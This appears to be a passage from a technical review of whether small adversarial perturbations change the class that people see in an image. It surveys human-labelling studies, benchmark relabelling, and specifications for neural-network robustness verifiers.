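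The architecture of the MNIST networks gives a reason to doubt that people see the same thing in all images that follow the same patterns. The input has 784 pixels, but the first layer has only 256 neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the pixels. The pixels can therefore change in at least 528 independent directions without affecting any of these sums. If no sum changes, no later activation changes either, so the altered image follows the same patterns as the original. The changes can continue until some pixel reaches black or white. Because people look at the pixels themselves, they may well see something else in the altered image.

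The 24 matches in the table may be errors of this kind, or they may be images with doubtful labels. The paper favours the second explanation, and shows a test image labelled 7 that it says follows the verified pattern for 1 and looks like a 1 to people. However, its table lists no image labelled 7 that follows the pattern for 1 at δ = 0.99. The paper reports no test in which people labelled either these images or new ones generated to follow a pattern.

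### What approximate alignment can achieve

Lemma 4 rules out an easy way to construct a distance that works for all pairs of images, but a certificate requires the same-class assumption to hold only around one chosen centre. The region may leave out any number of other images of that class. In the one-pixel example, the difference in brightness is misaligned, yet the assumption holds for a region centred at 0.40 with any radius below 0.10.

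A distance can therefore improve on pixel norms by allowing for a few changes known to preserve the class. For example, the distance from x to x′ could be the smallest ℓ∞ distance between x′ and any copy of x shifted by at most one pixel horizontally and one vertically. There are nine such copies, counting x itself, so the region at radius 2/255 consists of nine ordinary ℓ∞ balls. A verifier can check them one at a time, which takes about nine times as much computation as checking one ball.

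The shifted black-and-white picture is now at distance 0, whereas an ordinary ℓ∞ ball needed a radius of 1 to include it. To construct this distance, we only need to know that a one-pixel shift doesn't change what a photograph shows; we don't need a perfect classifier. The distance is still misaligned in the sense of Definition 3. But if the same-class assumption holds for each of the nine balls, and the shifts preserve the class, it holds for the whole region. Sharif and colleagues caution that combining measures doesn't fix them, and here too the assumption fails for the region if any one ball contains another class.

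Approximate distances can also be compared. If people relabel images equally rarely in two regions, even when someone searches for class changes, the better region is the one that contains more of the images people put in the same class. This comparison would show whether LPIPS or an activation pattern improves on a pixel ball for a particular task. It would not prove that a region contains only one human class, and images near a boundary might still need a smaller radius or a specification that accepts more than one label.

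A distance measure can be less accurate for testing than for proof, because a person can discard any image an attack finds if its class has changed. Salamati and colleagues let people choose the closest images during the search, so they did not need a formula for similarity.

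## Whether small changes alter the class people see

The altered digits show that people can see a new class inside a ball, but at radii about ten times those that verifiers commonly use for photographs. Other researchers have shown people photographs with adversarial changes, and some conclude that the changes mislead people too. If changes within 8/255 made people see a different class, the same-class assumption would fail for ordinary photographs. The experiments differ in how long people looked, how large the changes were and what question people answered. The question matters a lot, because people who must choose between two pictures can favour the more cat-like one without seeing a cat in either.

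### Photographs on screen for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether changes that fool many networks also fool people. They attacked ten networks at once, because a change that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They also gave each network a first layer that blurs the image away from the centre, as the eye does.

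In each session, the 38 participants had to tell cats from dogs, spiders from snakes, or broccoli from cabbage. They saw a photograph for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), then ten high-contrast noise patterns for 20 milliseconds each, and pressed one of two buttons. The changes to the photographs had an ℓ∞ norm of 32/255, four times the usual 8/255, and people could see them.

As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each change upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped change is just as large and has much the same texture, but it no longer lines up with the picture. Flipped changes altered the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the upright ones succeeded on 57% to 89%.

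People made more mistakes with the upright changes, but the difference was modest. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which republished the experiment alongside new ones, reports a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. When each person is counted once for each pair of classes, accuracy was lower with the upright change in 61 of 91 cases.

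In another condition, the photograph showed something from neither of the two classes people could choose, such as an aeroplane, and was changed by 40/255 towards one of those classes. People chose that class more than half the time, so the changes carry some information about the target class that people can use, rather than only degrading the image. But because people could not answer "aeroplane", this condition cannot show whether they still saw one.

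Elsayed and colleagues make the same-class assumption at 32/255, which is that a change of this size is too small to alter the true class. They therefore count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the unaltered photograph. They justify the assumption by saying that people with no time limit generally still see the original class, and they invite readers to check the printed examples.

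Their result therefore depends on who counts as the oracle 𝒪. Some of these changes altered the answers of people who saw a picture for 63 milliseconds, but most did not alter the answers of people who could look for as long as they liked. An oracle with unlimited time suits verification better, because the certificate is supposed to show that the network's answer is correct, and a hurried glance is a poor standard of correctness. But as Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge, nobody could then show that a change had fooled people with unlimited time unless there were a better standard of truth than those people's labels.

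The researchers saw a different effect in one photograph they left out of the experiment, which shows a cat that already looks rather like a dog. They judged that even a change of 8/255 made it look more dog-like on long viewing. The assumption should fail first for images this close to the boundary between two classes for human viewers, but the researchers did not ask participants to classify this one.

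### Unlimited time and a forced choice

Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the test with cats and dogs, using 50 new participants and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the upright changes and 8.9% with the flipped control. At 32/255, the changes therefore still have a small effect when people have time to look carefully. They accept that part of this effect may arise because the upright change covers details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped change leaves those details visible.

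Their main experiments used smaller changes, of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side, for as long as they wanted, and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Each experiment had nearly 400 participants. In one version, both copies showed a cat, one altered to make networks more confident of "cat" and the other to make them less confident. In another version, the photograph showed neither of the classes that the copies were altered towards. For example, a participant might see two copies of a photograph of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and have to pick the more cat-like one.

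People picked the copy that the networks favoured slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. In the version with unrelated photographs, they did so on 52% of trials at 2/255. Averaged over all four sizes, the rate was 55% to 57%. A network not used to design the changes favoured the predicted copy 85.3% of the time at 2/255. Inattentive participants pull the human rate towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

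These choices can shift without any change in the class people see. In the one-pixel example, people call every brightness below 0.50 dark. If they saw 0.30 and 0.40 together, they would pick 0.40 as the lighter one nearly every time but still call both dark. The choice rate could therefore reach 100% without either image crossing a human class boundary. A rate of 52% shows only that the change slightly affects what people see.

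This finding does weaken the argument that people can't see the changes, though, because changes of two steps have a barely detectable effect on people's choices (the two copies can differ from each other by up to four steps). At 2/255 and above, the same-class assumption has to depend on the claim that people can see the change but still give the image the same class.

Veerabadran and colleagues tested this claim by asking people to classify altered images one at a time. They report relatively few errors even at 16/255, twice the usual radius, and conclude that the changes don't alter the class people see. This is direct evidence for the same-class assumption on photographs, but only for the changes they tried, which they designed with networks trained in the ordinary way. Other images in the same ball might still look like another class.

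### Guessing the label that a machine chose

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments to test whether people can work out why a network gives a strange answer. They told participants that a machine had labelled a set of pictures, sometimes with surprising labels, and in most of the experiments asked them to guess the machine's label. They reported that 81% to 98% of participants did better than chance, and concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to a machine's errors.

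In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected to this way of counting. In the experiments with 48 pictures and 48 possible labels, participants counted as agreeing with the machine if they matched it on just two pictures, and half of those who matched it on only one were counted too. They calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing. None of the 335 real participants in those experiments matched the machine on even half of the pictures.

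Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead:

| Pictures | Choice | Chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74% |
| Fooling patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 50% | 62% |
| Fooling patterns | 48 labels | 2% | 10% |
| Coloured static | Eight pictures for one label | 12.5% | 29% |
| Altered digits | Nine digits | 11% | 16% |
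| Photographs with a noisy patch | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 73% |
| Objects with an altered texture | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 60% |

Dujmović and colleagues also ran five experiments of their own. In the first, they asked people to choose between the machine's label for each of ten fooling patterns and three other labels that shared some visible feature with the pattern. For a glowing orange curve that a network labelled a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People chose the machine's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time. People seem to have used colour and shape to rule out labels, which works only if the other labels are implausible. In another experiment, the researchers generated patches of static that networks labelled confidently, and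 people agreed with those labels no more often than chance.

This dispute has little bearing on perturbation balls, because a program generated most of the pictures from scratch rather than by slightly changing an existing image. These fooling patterns therefore have no original class to preserve. All the pictures in the new experiments by Dujmović and colleagues were of this kind.

Three of the sets that Zhou and Firestone used start from a recognisable object. The attack on the digits changed up to 14% of the pixels, about 110 of 784. The attack on the photographs put a patch of visible noise near a corner, covering about 2% of the picture. The attack on the three-dimensional objects changed their surface texture, so that a network classified an orange as a power drill from several angles. The patches and perhaps the digits are small changes under ℓ0. None of the three sets has the faint,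 even changes that an ℓ∞ ball of 8/255 allows. Zhou and Firestone chose visible changes deliberately. They doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the best-known image with a faint change, a photograph of a panda that a network labelled "gibbon".

The task also didn't let participants say what they took the picture to be, which is what the same-class assumption is about. With the digits, they had to choose a digit other than the one they first saw. With the patched photographs, they chose between the machine's label and its label for some other picture, so someone who saw a subway train had to choose between, say, "milk can" and "jaguar". Zhou and Firestone themselves point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. People have separate concepts for looking like something and appearing to be it, while a network has only one list of labels.

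### Changes designed with a robust network

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), 119 participants looked at a photograph for 200 milliseconds, with no noise pattern afterwards. They then chose one of nine labels, with no time limit: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect.

Gaziv and colleagues used a program to alter photographs of 224 by 224 pixels so that a network would misclassify them. The program changed each photograph in hundreds or thousands of small steps, keeping the ℓ2 length of the total change within a fixed limit. They attacked a standard network and robust networks of the same design, which they call "robustified". In one experiment, the aim was any wrong class, and in another it was a particular one, such as crab for a photograph of a dog.

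*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* first tested people's responses to random noise. Its supplement reports an error rate of 11.6% on unaltered photographs and 13.4% with random noise of ℓ2 length up to 30, a difference within the margin of error. On this evidence, people's answers look stable throughout a ball of radius 30. Changes designed with the standard network also had almost no effect on people, which supported the same conclusion.

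When changes were designed with a robust network at a budget of 30, about 90% of reports no longer named the original class. That budget is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, which is about 130. When the changes targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from random guessing among nine labels. Blending the photograph with one of the target class, within the same budget, had no effect.

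Random noise failed to reveal these images, just as it fails to reveal adversarial examples for networks, because they are too rare to find without a directed search. Standard networks are probably a poor guide for that search because they respond to faint patterns that people ignore. Training makes a robust network insensitive to many of those patterns, so an attack on it has to change something more substantial, which people are more likely to see.

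The comparison with Elsayed and colleagues also suggests that how researchers search for a change matters more than its size. They allowed each colour value to change by 32/255, which permits larger changes overall than a budget of 30 does, and they gave people less time to look. Yet their changes, designed with ten networks that had no robust training, raised the error rate by only a few points.

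Gaziv and colleagues varied the viewing time from 17 to 800 milliseconds at a budget of 20, and the effect was still there at the longest times, so a short glance doesn't explain it. Viewing time was still limited, but 800 milliseconds is long enough to recognise an animal. The result did not depend on the choice of photographs either. When the starting images were unrelated pictures found online or taken with a phone, people still chose the target 55% of the time.

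These figures are averages, so 60% could mean that people were split on every picture or that everyone reported a new class for some pictures. The 90% figure is more informative about the same-class assumption. If only 10% of reports on average name the original class, at most a fifth of the photographs can have kept that class in at least half of their reports. The assumption therefore fails at this radius for most of the photographs tested, whether or not people agreed on a new class.

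Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that a partial match between the class boundaries of robust networks and those of people is enough to explain why such changes work on people. The effect therefore doesn't show that the two draw boundaries in the same places. Whether or not they do, people's reports directly show that the same-class assumption fails at a budget of 30.

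### How a budget of 30 compares with 8/255

Gaziv and colleagues call 30 a low budget, and it is small compared with the distance between photographs. Whether it is small by the standards of verification takes some arithmetic. They state that colour values run from 0 to 1 and that each image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them. For a change δ to n values,

‖δ‖₂ = √n × (root-mean-square change per value).

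Here √n is about 388, so a budget of 30 is a root-mean-square change of 30/388 ≈ 0.077, or about 20/255.

The largest change to any value is at least the root-mean-square change, so a change of length 30 must alter some colour value by at least about 20/255. This puts it outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. The longest change inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε moves every value by ε and has length ε√n, which is 6.1 for a radius of 4/255 and 12.2 for 8/255.

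| ℓ2 length | Root-mean-square change | What has this length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/255 | The training radius of the robust network that disrupted people most |
| 6.1 | 4/255 | The longest change in an ℓ∞ ball of 4/255 |
| 12.2 | 8/255 | The longest change in an ℓ∞ ball of 8/255 |
| 20 | 13/255 | The changes in the viewing-time test |
| 30 | 20/255 | The changes that moved 90% of reports |
| 130 | 85/255 | The difference between two typical photographs |

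The main result does not refute the same-class assumption at 4/255 or 8/255, because the changes that altered people's reports are about two and a half times as long as the longest change in the 8/255 ball.

Gaziv and colleagues tested fourteen budgets, from 0.1 to 50, and results at the smaller ones would be closer to what an 8/255 ball allows. For one network, they report that the changes first led people to choose the target more than 10% of the time at a budget of 9. This would be a weak effect, since most people would still choose something else, but a budget of 9 is within the range of lengths in an 8/255 ball. The figure is hard to interpret, however, because the same list gives 196 for another network, far above any budget they tested.

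Even a clear result at an ℓ2 length of 12 would not show whether people see one class inside an ℓ∞ ball, because an ℓ2 budget lets a program concentrate the change in a few pixels. A length of 12.2 is enough to turn 49 pixels from black to white, which an ℓ∞ ball of 8/255 forbids. To test that ball, researchers would have to use a robust network to design changes under the ℓ∞ limit and ask people to name the results. Gaziv and colleagues made some images under ℓ∞ limits and judged them comparable to the ℓ2 images, but they did this by looking at the images themselves rather than by asking participants.

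At a budget of 30, people's answers were stable under random noise and standard attacks, yet the ball contained more than one class. The experiment therefore matters for smaller radii too, because it shows that such stability isn't enough to establish that a ball contains a single class. The naming test by Veerabadran and colleagues at 16/255 also relied on standard networks, so it makes class changes at 8/255 look rare but doesn't exclude them.

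Gaziv and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds, because a network that resembles human vision more closely might yield smaller changes that have the same effect. They also found that changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted a robust network. That gap leaves some room to find more effective changes, but it may also mean that people are more stable than the networks.

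### Noticing a change of 8/255

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) directly tested whether people notice changes at the radii verifiers use, which is a different question from whether those changes alter the class people see. In the study, 330 people viewed photographs of birds one at a time and judged whether each had been altered. Each participant judged 50 images, which were ten photographs shown unaltered and with adversarial changes of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Beforehand, participants saw examples of an unaltered image, a strongly altered one and a barely altered one.

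People almost always missed the smallest changes. They spotted the change in more than half of cases at 4/255 and above, and in more than 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8/255 are too easy to notice to count as fully successful, and that smaller ones are more dangerous because a human operator would not catch them.

That is a sensible conclusion about security, but it doesn't establish which class people saw. Someone who notices faint grain over a picture of a hummingbird usually still sees a hummingbird. Redgrave and Czajka never asked participants to name the bird, and most of the online participants could not have done so anyway, because the dataset has 200 species. The oracle for this task would have to be someone who knows birds, just as the oracle for a tumour scan is a medical expert. Species can differ in small markings, so a change that leaves a bird recognisable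 as a bird could conceivably alter the species an expert sees.

Failing to notice a change is better evidence about class, but it also has limits. Deciding whether a single picture looks tampered with is harder than comparing it with the original, so people may miss changes that they could see if the two pictures were side by side. The choices at 2/255 in the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues suggest this. The result also concerns only changes designed to fool two particular networks, and the experiment by Sen and colleagues suggests that other changes of the same size may be easier to see.

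### Images that divide people

Near a human boundary, the answer may also depend on the viewer. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to produce images on which people disagree. They used a program that generates realistic handwritten digits and steered it with two networks, so that one would classify the result as a 3, for instance, and the other as a 7. For other images, they used one network and aimed for an output split evenly between the two digits. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 images.

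More than half of the images drew clearly mixed answers from people. At first, the networks were poor at predicting which ones. For one network, the correlation between its uncertainty about an image and people's disagreement about it was 0.08. It rose to 0.74 after Wei and colleagues trained the network on people's answers. An image on a network's class boundary is therefore not necessarily on the boundary people see.

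Some of the disagreement came from consistent differences in how people read certain ambiguous shapes. Wei and colleagues also trained a separate network for each participant, and for 241 of the 246 it predicted that person's answers better than a network trained on the whole group. For these images, the oracle's answer depends on whom researchers ask, and taking the majority answer of several observers hides a real difference between them.

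The digits that Wei and colleagues generated show that the human boundary between classes is a band rather than a line. They don't show that a small ball around a clear digit contains one that people disagree about, because the digits were generated from scratch, with no limit on their distance from any original. In the one-pixel example, some people might start calling the pixel light at a brightness of 0.47, and others only at 0.53. A ball of radius 0.08 around 0.40 reaches 0.48, so it would satisfy the same-class assumption for the majority but not for every viewer.

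## How often benchmark failures are images that people also relabel

A robustness benchmark records a failure whenever an attack finds an image in the ball for which the network does not output the original label. If people would not give the image that label either, the failure is not evidence of a sensitivity error. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by attacking a robust network and asking people to label the resulting images.

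### People's labels for 2,629 failures

Their best network classified 93.68% of the unaltered test images correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, its accuracy at 8/255 fell to 73.71%. It therefore failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including the 632 it got wrong without any attack.

Three members of the research group labelled the attacked versions at home over several days. For each image they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They also labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions and gave the original label for 44% of them.

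Because there are only ten classes, some right answers are lucky guesses. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore called an image valid only if at least two of the four judges gave the original label or one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. The invalid images make up 27.7% of the failures and 7.3% of the test set.

For 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The researchers call these images deceptive. In one example a perturbed cat looks like a bird, and in another a perturbed horse looks like a dog. They call the other invalid images ambiguous, because no object is clear in them. Either kind violates the same-class assumption if people could recognise the original, but the network's new answer matches what people see only in the deceptive images.

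So the assumption fails at 8/255 for some CIFAR-10 photographs, even though photographs with different labels are at least 0.212 apart. People made few errors at 16/255 in the naming test by Veerabadran and colleagues, but those changes came from networks trained in the ordinary way, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues attacked a robust one. Gaziv and colleagues had found the same contrast between ordinary and robust networks with larger changes. The size of the pictures may matter too, since a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has little detail to help people see past a misleading change.

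The figure of 727 is rough and could be too high or too low. The validity rule is lenient, because one confident person outweighs two who saw something else. GPT-4's vote can change an image from invalid to valid, but not the reverse. The judges read on the web page that the images were altered, which may have led them to distrust their first impression. All three of these would make the count too low.

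However, some of the 727 images were probably hard to label before anyone attacked them. The three people gave the original label for an average of 64% of the attacked images. That was 25% lower than their accuracy on the unaltered versions, so they must have missed the label on more than a tenth of those too. The panel was also small, with only three colleagues, and Bartoldson et al. have put some of the images in an online quiz so that other people can add their answers.

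### The estimate that people reach 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the average person would label 90.46% of all 10,000 attacked images correctly. The sum behind this figure is simple. The three people were right about 1,675 of the 2,629 failures on average, and the researchers assume that they would also be right about the other 7,371 images:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.46%.

Nobody labelled the 7,371 images. If people got one in twenty of them wrong, the estimate would fall to about 86.8%, so the researchers describe their figure as an upper bound. They also point out that it doesn't measure how people would do against an attack aimed at them, since AutoAttack generated these images to fool the network.

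Separate evidence from Bartoldson and colleagues seems to support the figure. They trained many networks of different sizes on synthetic data of varying amount and quality, then fitted formulas to the results. One formula predicts that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic data. They take the match with the human estimate as a sign that invalid images make a perfect score impossible.

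The match is less impressive than it looks. Their best network is still 16 percentage points below the predicted ceiling, so the formula has to extrapolate a long way. They also fitted a second formula, whose limiting loss (a measure of error) is 0.52 instead of 0.48. Their own conversion from loss to accuracy,

accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss,

turns these into 86.8% and 89.8%. And the two estimates concern different situations, because the formulas describe a network facing images designed to fool it, while the people faced images designed to fool something else. The relabelled images are much better evidence about the same-class assumption than the agreement between these two numbers.

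### What relabelling does to a benchmark score

Removing the 727 invalid images leaves 9,273, of which the network classifies 7,371 correctly under attack, so its accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Estimated human accuracy rises from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap between the network and people hardly changes. Invalid images therefore explain only part of the network's 2,629 failures. Most of the failures are on images that at least one person could confidently name, or that two judges got right.

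The correction can only raise the score, because the judges looked only at images the network had failed on. If AutoAttack changed what people see in any of the other 7,371 images, the benchmark still counts the network's unchanged answer as correct.

RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this test, still uses the original labels. In April 2026 the network from 2024 was in first place with its uncorrected 73.71%. The runner-up, which is the same network with an extra operation, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack. Accuracy on the leaderboard has risen well above the 44.04% listed for the network of Mądry and colleagues. As networks improve, invalid images may well account for a growing share of the failures, since an attack on a more robust network has to change more of what people look at.

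The only other report of relabelling at 8/255 among these sources is anecdotal. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing two attacked images to a lecture audience in Lausanne in November 2024. The attacks had changed a network's answer from "house" to "road" and from "sea" to "mountain". Most of the audience, choosing from a short list of classes, gave the same wrong answers as the network. Fort writes that successful attacks on this network "not infrequently" produce such images, but he gives no count. He had chosen the two images, and the short list may have left out answers that people would have preferred.

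The rest of Fort's note shows why a relabelled image counts against the same-class assumption only if someone has checked its distance from the original. A team that included Tramèr had reported reducing the accuracy of Fort's defence almost to zero. Their program attacked each image in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the result of the previous one. It limited the change to 8/255 in each round, not in total, so the final image could differ from the original by up to 160/255. Tramèr publicly acknowledged the mistake.

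### Counterexamples from a verifier

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, asked how many of a verifier's counterexamples a domain expert would accept as errors. Their oracle O differs from 𝒪 in returning a set of labels, so that a badly written digit can count as both a 0 and a 6. A counterexample x′ is

- a true positive if N(x′) ∉ O(x′), which means that the expert rejects the network's answer;
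- a false positive if N(x′) ∈ O(x′), which means that the expert accepts it.

This differs from asking whether the class people see has changed. If a digit looks like either a 0 or a 6, an answer of "6" counts as a false positive even if most people would still say 0. If an image has become unrecognisable, any answer counts as a true positive, even though the same-class assumption has failed.

They ran αβ-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 verification contest, on three MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks. They chose 1,000 images at random from each dataset and used perturbation radii from earlier contests, 0.03 and 0.05 for MNIST and 0.03 (just under 8/255) for CIFAR-10. The verifier found thousands of counterexamples, too many for people to label, so they used a group of other networks in place of the expert. The group had nine networks for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. It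 accepted a label if about 30% of its members gave it, or three networks for MNIST and four for CIFAR-10.

Afzal and colleagues report false-positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10. In their tables, each rate holds for only one network, at a radius of 0.03. Across all networks and radii, 190 of 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) were false positives.

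The MNIST counts also suggest that most false positives come from digits that were already ambiguous in the dataset, such as a 0 that resembles a 6. When the radius increases from 0.03 to 0.05, the number of true positives rises from 1,254 to 1,876, while the number of false positives barely changes, from 94 to 96. If the changes to the images were turning digits into other digits, a larger radius should produce more false positives.

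Afzal and colleagues then visually checked the counterexamples for one network from each dataset. For MNIST, they rejected 13 of the group's 48 false positives and found 44 more among its 647 true positives. That makes 79 false positives among 695 counterexamples, or 11.4%. (The paper prints 12.86%, which cannot be right because it also gives the share of true positives as 88.63%, and the two must add up to 100%.) For CIFAR-10, the corrected count is 35 of 615, or 5.7%.

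These rates cannot be compared directly with the 27.7% of failures that Bartoldson and colleagues called invalid, because that figure includes images in which people saw nothing clear. Their deceptive images are the closer match. The table compares the cases in which people accepted or shared the network's new answer.

| Source of the failures | Cases | Share of failures | Share of all images chosen |
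|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, AutoAttack | about 284 | 10.8% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03, verifier | 35 | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| MNIST, 0.03, verifier | 79 | 11.4% | 7.9% |

The two CIFAR-10 results are closer in the last column than in the one before it. The share of failures that are false positives depends heavily on how many ordinary errors a network makes. The CIFAR-10 network that Afzal and colleagues checked by eye was easy to fool, and the verifier found a counterexample for 615 of the 667 images with a reported result. Most of these were ordinary errors, not false positives. A low share of false positives may therefore mean only that the network makes many ordinary errors.

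### Specifications that accept several labels

If an image could reasonably be a 1 or a 7, a verifier can accept either answer. Afzal and colleagues write E(x) for the set of labels that the group of networks gives the original image x:

E(x) = {y : at least k networks in the group give x the label y}.

If no label gets k votes, they lower k until one does. They then replace local robustness with the requirement that N(x) ∈ E(x) and

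for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, N(x′) ∈ E(x).

The verifier searches the ball for a violation, meaning an image on which some class outside E(x) scores at least as high as every class in E(x). When E(x) contains one label, the property being checked is ordinary local robustness plus the requirement that the network assign that label to the centre image.

They tested the new specification on the MNIST network they had checked by eye, again at a radius of 0.03:

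| Result | Ordinary specification | Several labels allowed |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, checked by eye | 79 | 22 |
| True positives, checked by eye | 616 | 660 |
| Certificates | 294 | 307 |
| Timeouts | 4 | 4 |

False positives fell from 11.4% of counterexamples to 3.2%. Afzal and colleagues conclude that ordinary local robustness is too strict, so verifiers fail to certify networks that an expert would trust. The table gives only limited support for this, because removing 57 false positives produced only 13 more certificates. The other 44 cases became true positives, because the verifier found an indefensible answer in the same ball once the defensible ones were allowed. In one example, the verifier first reported an altered 7 that the network classified as a 1. When the specification allowed both 1 and 7, it found another altered version that the network classified as an 8.

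A verifier normally stops at one counterexample per ball, so even if people agree with the network about that image, the network may still be wrong about other images in the ball. This is a reason to drop the invalid images from a benchmark, as Bartoldson and colleagues propose, instead of counting the deceptive ones as correct answers.

The new specification uses a group of other networks to predict what people see, and they do this poorly. The group identified 35 of the 79 false positives that Afzal and colleagues found by eye in the MNIST sample, and 8 of the 35 in the CIFAR-10 sample. Many of these networks were trained on the same images as the network under test, so they may well share its mistakes. If enough of them make the same mistake, the specification treats the wrong label as plausible.

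Allowing more labels also strengthens the premise that links a certificate to a correct answer. The certificate proves that N(x′) is in E(x). To conclude that the answer is acceptable, we need

E(x) ⊆ O(x′) for every x′ in the ball,

so every permitted label must be acceptable for every image in the ball. Suppose E(x) is {1, 7} and the ball contains some images that are plainly 7s. A network that reads those as 1s still passes. A longer list of labels makes the proof easier to obtain but the premise less likely to be true.

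The method also does not help when the original is clear but its ball contains another class, because E(x) depends only on the original. In the one-pixel example at a radius of 0.12, the original's only label is "dark", so a network fails if it correctly labels the brightest images in the ball "light". The method handles ambiguous originals, but the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues and many of the deceptive photographs started from clear ones.

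Other specifications loosen the requirement without using a group of networks. *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks* (Afzal, Akshay and Gupta, 2025), by three of the same four researchers, describes several. One, taken from earlier work, lets the user list in advance sets of classes that the network may confuse, such as cars and trucks. This brings human judgement back into the specification, but the judgement is about classes in general, not the particular images in the ball.

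Another option is to ignore counterexamples about which the network is unsure. The network must satisfy

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, N(x′) = N(x) or the confidence in N(x′) is below τ.

Confidence here is the probability that the network assigns to its answer, which depends on exponentials of the scores and is awkward for a verifier. The researchers replace it with the gap between the two highest scores. If the top score leads by δ and there are m classes, the confidence lies between

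1 / (1 + (m − 1)e^(−δ)) and 1 / (1 + e^(−δ)).

For τ = 80%, they set the upper limit to 0.8, which gives δ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If the verifier finds no wrong answer with a lead of at least δ, the network gives no wrong answer in the ball with more than 80% confidence. But with ten classes, a wrong answer with that lead can have confidence as low as 31%, so the verifier may report a counterexample whose confidence is well below the 80% threshold.

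In one of their examples, a network is 86% confident that a photograph shows a horse. A change within 16/255 makes it answer "deer" with 24% confidence, and no counterexample in the ball exceeds the 80% threshold, so the network satisfies the new specification. This doesn't show that people would find the altered photograph ambiguous. Wei and colleagues found that a network's uncertainty about a digit hardly predicted people's disagreement until they trained the network on people's answers. People also confidently misnamed some of the deceptive photographs, so the assumption can fail even when people give a clear answer.

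### Radii in the verification contests

How relevant these results are to verification depends on the radii that verifiers use. The yearly verification contest has included CIFAR-10 problems at 2/255 and 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid images at 8/255. None of these relabelling studies tested 2/255, which allows only a quarter as much change to each colour value.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of CIFAR-10 problems with an even smaller radius, 1/255, for vision transformers, a type of network that is hard to verify. In another set, based on ImageNet, the changes range from one pixel to all 150,528 colour values. Some sets don't involve images. In one, a network predicts settings for a power grid and the verifier checks that they respect physical limits, so the same-class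 assumption doesn't arise.

| Test | Dataset | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, 2025 contest | CIFAR-10 | 1/255 |
| Other problems from the yearly contest | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
| Counterexample study, radii from earlier contests | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 (7.65/255) |
| Counterexample study, radii from earlier contests | MNIST | 0.03 and 0.05 |
| Leaderboard and relabelling study | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 |

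The contest organisers do not ask people about any image. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a counterexample if running the network on it confirms that it violates the specification. A tool therefore earns full points even if people would give the image the same new label as the network.

The designers of the transformer problems also removed test images before the contest. They ran an attack with 1,000 restarts on each image and dropped those for which it succeeded and those that a simple method could already verify. The remaining problems are hard but probably provable. This filtering also removes any ball in which the attack found an image that both people and the network would relabel. If people would relabel an image in one of the remaining balls, the network most likely would not.

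### Why failures say little about certified images

These studies found all their relabelled images because a network changed its answer. The network's answer never changes inside a certified ball, so nobody is shown an image to judge, and any invariance error goes unnoticed.

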